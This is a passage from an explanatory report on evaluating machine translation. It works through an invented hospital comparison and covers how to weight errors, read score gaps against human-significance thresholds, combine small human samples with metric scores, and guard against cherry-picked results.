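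A heavier penalty for all major errors would hardly help the hospital. Alder has 34 major errors and Birch has 32, so Alder would stay ahead until a major error cost more than 55 minor ones. What the hospital needs is a separate weight for wrong numbers, doses and names. If each of these costs c points and all other errors keep their usual penalties, the totals for the leaflets are

Alder = 10c + 115 and Birch = c + 205.

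| Cost of a wrong number, dose or name | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (usual penalty) | 165 | 210 |
| 10 | 215 | 215 |
| 25 | 365 | 230 |
| 100 | 1,115 | 305 |

An evaluator who must give a single ranking of the systems should publish the weights with it and say where the ranking changes. For the leaflets, it changes at c = 10. An evaluator who varied only the severity weights would have missed this change and called Alder's lead robust.

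### The reasons for the other items

Evaluators should report accuracy and fluency separately, either in their own rows or as the two axes of a chart, because good systems often differ in which they do better. With many systems, evaluators can also mark those that no other system beats on both measures. Of the five review summarizers compared earlier, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 meet this criterion for naturalness and coverage. This narrows the list to two without assigning weights, though a small rating error could wrongly eliminate a system that is nearly as good.

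The three metrics come from different families, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Neither system's developer should have used any of them to build it. Lavie and colleagues warn developers against judging versions of a system by any metric that played a role in its training. If Alder's developer had used COMET-22 to choose training data or outputs, the evaluator should drop or label that row.

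Evaluators should also report the exact settings for each metric. According to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), BLEU scores aren't comparable if researchers processed the references differently, for instance by splitting them into words differently. The paper also reports that researchers often leave these settings out, and it recommends a tool that prints them as a short version string. For an LLM judge, the equivalent settings are the model version and the full prompt.

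Catastrophic outputs need their own row because they are rare enough to barely change an average. At 25 points each, Alder's three would add only 0.075 points per passage across the test. A random sample of 200 outputs would also have about an even chance of containing none of them. The evaluator therefore has to search all 1,000 outputs, for example with a language detector and a length check, and have a person confirm what these find. Metric scores aren't enough for this search. In 2025, translations in the wrong dialect or script reached WMT's human raters because the automatic evaluation had flagged no major problem.

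Results by language and domain also matter because a good average can include a language that the system can hardly write. Results for these smaller groups are less certain, however. Suppose the 95 per cent confidence interval for Alder's lead of 0.50 points runs from 0.1 to 0.9 on the full sample. For one language and text type, with a quarter of the passages, the interval would be about twice as wide, so even a lead of the same size could be due to chance. Without an interval for each group, readers can't tell which results to rely on.

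The sample that people rate should be random if readers are to treat its error rates as typical. WMT had people rate only the half of its 2025 passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This is an efficient way to rank systems, but the error rates may not hold for ordinary text. Evaluators also have reason to pay experts to mark errors. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) reports that rating scales seem to work less well for finding problems of meaning in high-quality machine text, especially with crowd workers, who may secretly have a language model do the task.

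### What published papers report

Most research papers report much less than this. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. A growing number relied on BLEU alone, and the large majority did no significance testing, especially from 2016 on. Papers also increasingly copied BLEU scores from earlier work for comparison, which is risky because the settings may differ.

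*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers on machine translation, 81.5 per cent reported BLEU and only 26 per cent included a human evaluation. COMET, a trained metric, has been the second most common translation metric since 2022, which means that many researchers now add a trained metric to BLEU instead of replacing BLEU.

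Across all text generation, the share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent over the whole period. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used a judge, checked the judge against human raters. Many others could have done so with little extra work. Of 179 papers that used both a judge and human raters but didn't compare them, about three quarters used both to assess at least one of the same qualities.

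Yang and colleagues also had two annotators read 50 papers to see whether the researchers said what each metric was supposed to measure. The annotators found such a statement for only 21 to 36 per cent of the metrics mentioned, and just 6 per cent of the papers explained every metric. In a checklist at the end of the study, Yang and colleagues ask researchers to name the quality each metric stands for and to check an LLM judge against people separately for each quality. Separate checks matter because the judges' median correlation with people was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. A judge that has passed a test on overall quality may therefore still be a poor source of fluency scores.

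These figures are approximate, because the language models sometimes misread a paper. On a sample of 110 papers, the models' answers matched those of human readers 95 per cent of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge, but only 75 per cent on whether it used automatic metrics.

Checks on LLM judges are particularly scarce outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, of which only 33 focus on multilingual settings or on languages with little training data. Those 33 often used a single judge model and tended to rely too heavily on its verdicts.

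### How to read a score difference

When one system is ahead by 1 BLEU point, readers need to know whether it would still have the higher BLEU score on other passages of the same kind, and whether people would prefer it too. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap has to be to support each conclusion, using all the pairs of systems in the 14 language pairs with references at WMT25.

For the human thresholds, they tested whether the raters' scores for each pair of systems differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each size of metric gap. The curve cannot fall as the gap grows, and the threshold is the gap at which it reaches 80 per cent. They found the other thresholds in the same way, but tested whether the metric's own scores differed significantly by resampling the passages.

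| Metric | Gap for significance on the metric itself | Gap for a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A gap of 0.87 BLEU gives 80 per cent confidence that the difference is significant on BLEU itself, but the same confidence that people would also find a significant difference requires a gap of 3.0 BLEU. Many researchers treat 0.5 BLEU as a real improvement, which is below even the first threshold. For CometKiwi, the threshold for human judgments is more than ten times the threshold for significance on the metric itself, so a developer can easily get a "significant" CometKiwi gain that people wouldn't notice.

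In the invented report, Alder leads by 0.5 chrF, which is below both thresholds. Its leads of 0.011 on COMET-22 and 2 points with GPT-4.1 are above the first threshold but below the second. Alder would probably score higher again on new passages with these two metrics, but neither gap is large enough to predict a significant human preference with 80 per cent confidence. Even a gap above both thresholds would reflect only overall quality, so the hospital would learn nothing from it about doses.

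The thresholds are rules of thumb. They pool languages, although the same gap may mean different things in different languages. Significance also depends on the number of passages, so smaller gaps would be significant in a larger test. Lavie and colleagues say the thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation. A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two systems are equally good.

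### Combining a small human sample with many metric scores

Human ratings are expensive and metric scores may be biased, but an evaluator can use each to make up for the weakness of the other. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call their method prediction-powered evaluation. People rate both systems on a random sample of passages, and a metric scores both systems on the sample and on many more passages. The estimated difference in human scores between the two systems is

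estimate = H + λ × (M_rest − M_sample)

where H is the average human difference on the sample, M_sample is the metric's average difference on the same passages, and M_rest is its average difference on the passages that nobody rated. The number λ sets how much the metric counts.

The bracket corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If the metric favours system A more strongly on the sample than on the rest, the sample probably contains too many passages that suit A, and the formula lowers A's lead. If the metric always gives A three points too many, those points appear in both M_rest and M_sample and cancel out. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the metric is.

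Suppose that people rate 50 passages and prefer A by 4 points on average. The metric prefers A by 6 points on those 50 passages but by only 3 on the other 950. The best λ depends on how closely the human differences h and the metric's differences m move together from passage to passage:

λ = Cov(h, m) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(m))

Here L is the number of rated passages and U is the number of unrated ones. If the standard deviation is 20 for the human differences and 16 for the metric differences, and their correlation is 0.4, then λ is 128 / (1.053 × 256), or about 0.475. The estimate is 4 + 0.475 × (3 − 6), or about 2.6 points.

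| Method | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only, 50 passages | 4.0 | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| People and metric together | 2.6 | −2.5 to 7.7 |
| Metric only, 1,000 passages (metric's own scale) | 3.2 | 2.2 to 4.1 |

The combined interval is about as narrow as 59 human ratings would give, so adding the metric helped as much as collecting nine more ratings. The interval still includes zero, so the evaluator can't yet tell which system is better. The narrow interval from the metric alone doesn't account for the metric's bias, so it can't settle the matter, even though it appears to. Gao and colleagues found that intervals based only on the LLM judge GEMBA contained the true human difference about 30 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95 per cent. The combined intervals came close to 95 per cent and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

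The savings in human annotation are modest. When there are many more unrated passages than rated ones, the share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. On six WMT test sets from 2022 to 2024, the best metric for each would have saved between 9 and 19 per cent, and BLEU between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. To save half the annotation, a metric would need a correlation of about 0.71. Newer LLM judges may do better, but the study includes no metrics released after 2024.

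The metric that ranks systems best doesn't necessarily save the most human annotation. On the 2022 English-to-German test, the 2020 version of COMET came first of 31 metrics by soft pairwise accuracy but tenth by annotation saved, because the saving depends on how well a metric's scores track human ratings of individual passages.

Gao and colleagues recommend having both systems translate the same passages. On the three test sets from 2022, using separate passages for each system would have more than doubled the variance of a comparison based on human ratings. They also recommend choosing the significance test carefully when samples are small. In simulations with 20 human ratings and two equally good systems, the standard test wrongly showed one system to be better in up to 12.3 per cent of cases, instead of the intended 5 per cent. With a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs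 of the differences, the error rate stayed close to 5 per cent.

The same formula would work for accuracy points alone or for the number of wrong doses, because h can be any human measurement. If a metric's score barely changes when a dose is wrong, its correlation with the number of wrong doses would be near zero. λ would then be near zero too, and the hospital would have to rely on its own annotators.

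### Cost, clutter and convenient numbers

A full report takes much more time to produce than a COMET score. Translators in the trial of contrastive ESA needed 77.8 seconds per paragraph. At that rate, evaluating the sample of 200 passages for two systems takes about 8.6 hours, and naming the type of each error takes longer. A small research group can't do that for every experiment, but it could do it once for the system it publishes. When there are many systems, an evaluator can concentrate on the ones that are hardest to separate. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system but gradually sample the weaker ones less. This should make the order of the top systems more certain, though evaluators would learn less about the errors of weak systems.

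Readers may also ignore or misread a table with 15 rows, which would hold 300 entries in a comparison of 20 systems. The evaluator can print the few rows that matter most for a stated purpose and publish the marked errors as a data file, so that others can calculate the rest. For a hospital, the first row would cover wrong numbers, doses and names in leaflets.

A more serious objection is that a long report lets developers advertise whichever number suits them. Suppose two systems are equally good and an evaluator compares them on ten independent measures, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level. Each measure has a 2.5 per cent chance of significantly favouring a given system, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a developer can also choose among results for different languages and domains.

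A developer who reports a single score can still try several metrics and publish only the best result. Evaluators can guard against this by preregistering a primary measure, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Before anyone sees the results, they publish the measure, the test set, the scoring weights and the size of difference they would treat as meaningful. They still report results on the other measures, but label them as secondary. These results may suggest what to test next.

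The hospital should take the same precaution. If the two systems were equally likely to get a number, dose or name wrong in the leaflets, a split at least as uneven as ten errors to one would occur in only about one in 85 tests. That is strong evidence if the hospital named this measure in advance. If it noticed the difference only after looking through the whole table, it should repeat the comparison on new leaflets. Preregistration can't stop a developer from registering a measure known to favour its system, so the buyer or an independent evaluator should choose the measure.

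### When one score is enough

One score is usually enough for a general choice between two systems if the gap is well above the human threshold and neither developer tuned a system to the metric. This is because a much weaker system tends to be worse at most things. A buyer who could be badly hurt by one kind of error should still check for that error.

A single metric is also useful for routine regression checks. A developer who changes the software every night mainly wants to know whether something has broken, and can run the metric on the same passages each time. Two versions of one system behave mostly alike, so much of the metric's bias cancels out when the developer compares them. A sudden drop in the score is a reason to look for a fault. A steady score is weaker evidence, since the new version may make more errors that the metric misses, so the developer should run a fuller test before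 a release. The check also becomes unreliable if the change involves the metric, for example by using it to select training data.

The hospital can use a single score too, once its doctors and translators have agreed on the weights. If they set the penalty for a wrong number, dose or name at 25 points, for example, the leaflet scores are 3.65 points per passage for Alder and 2.30 for Birch.
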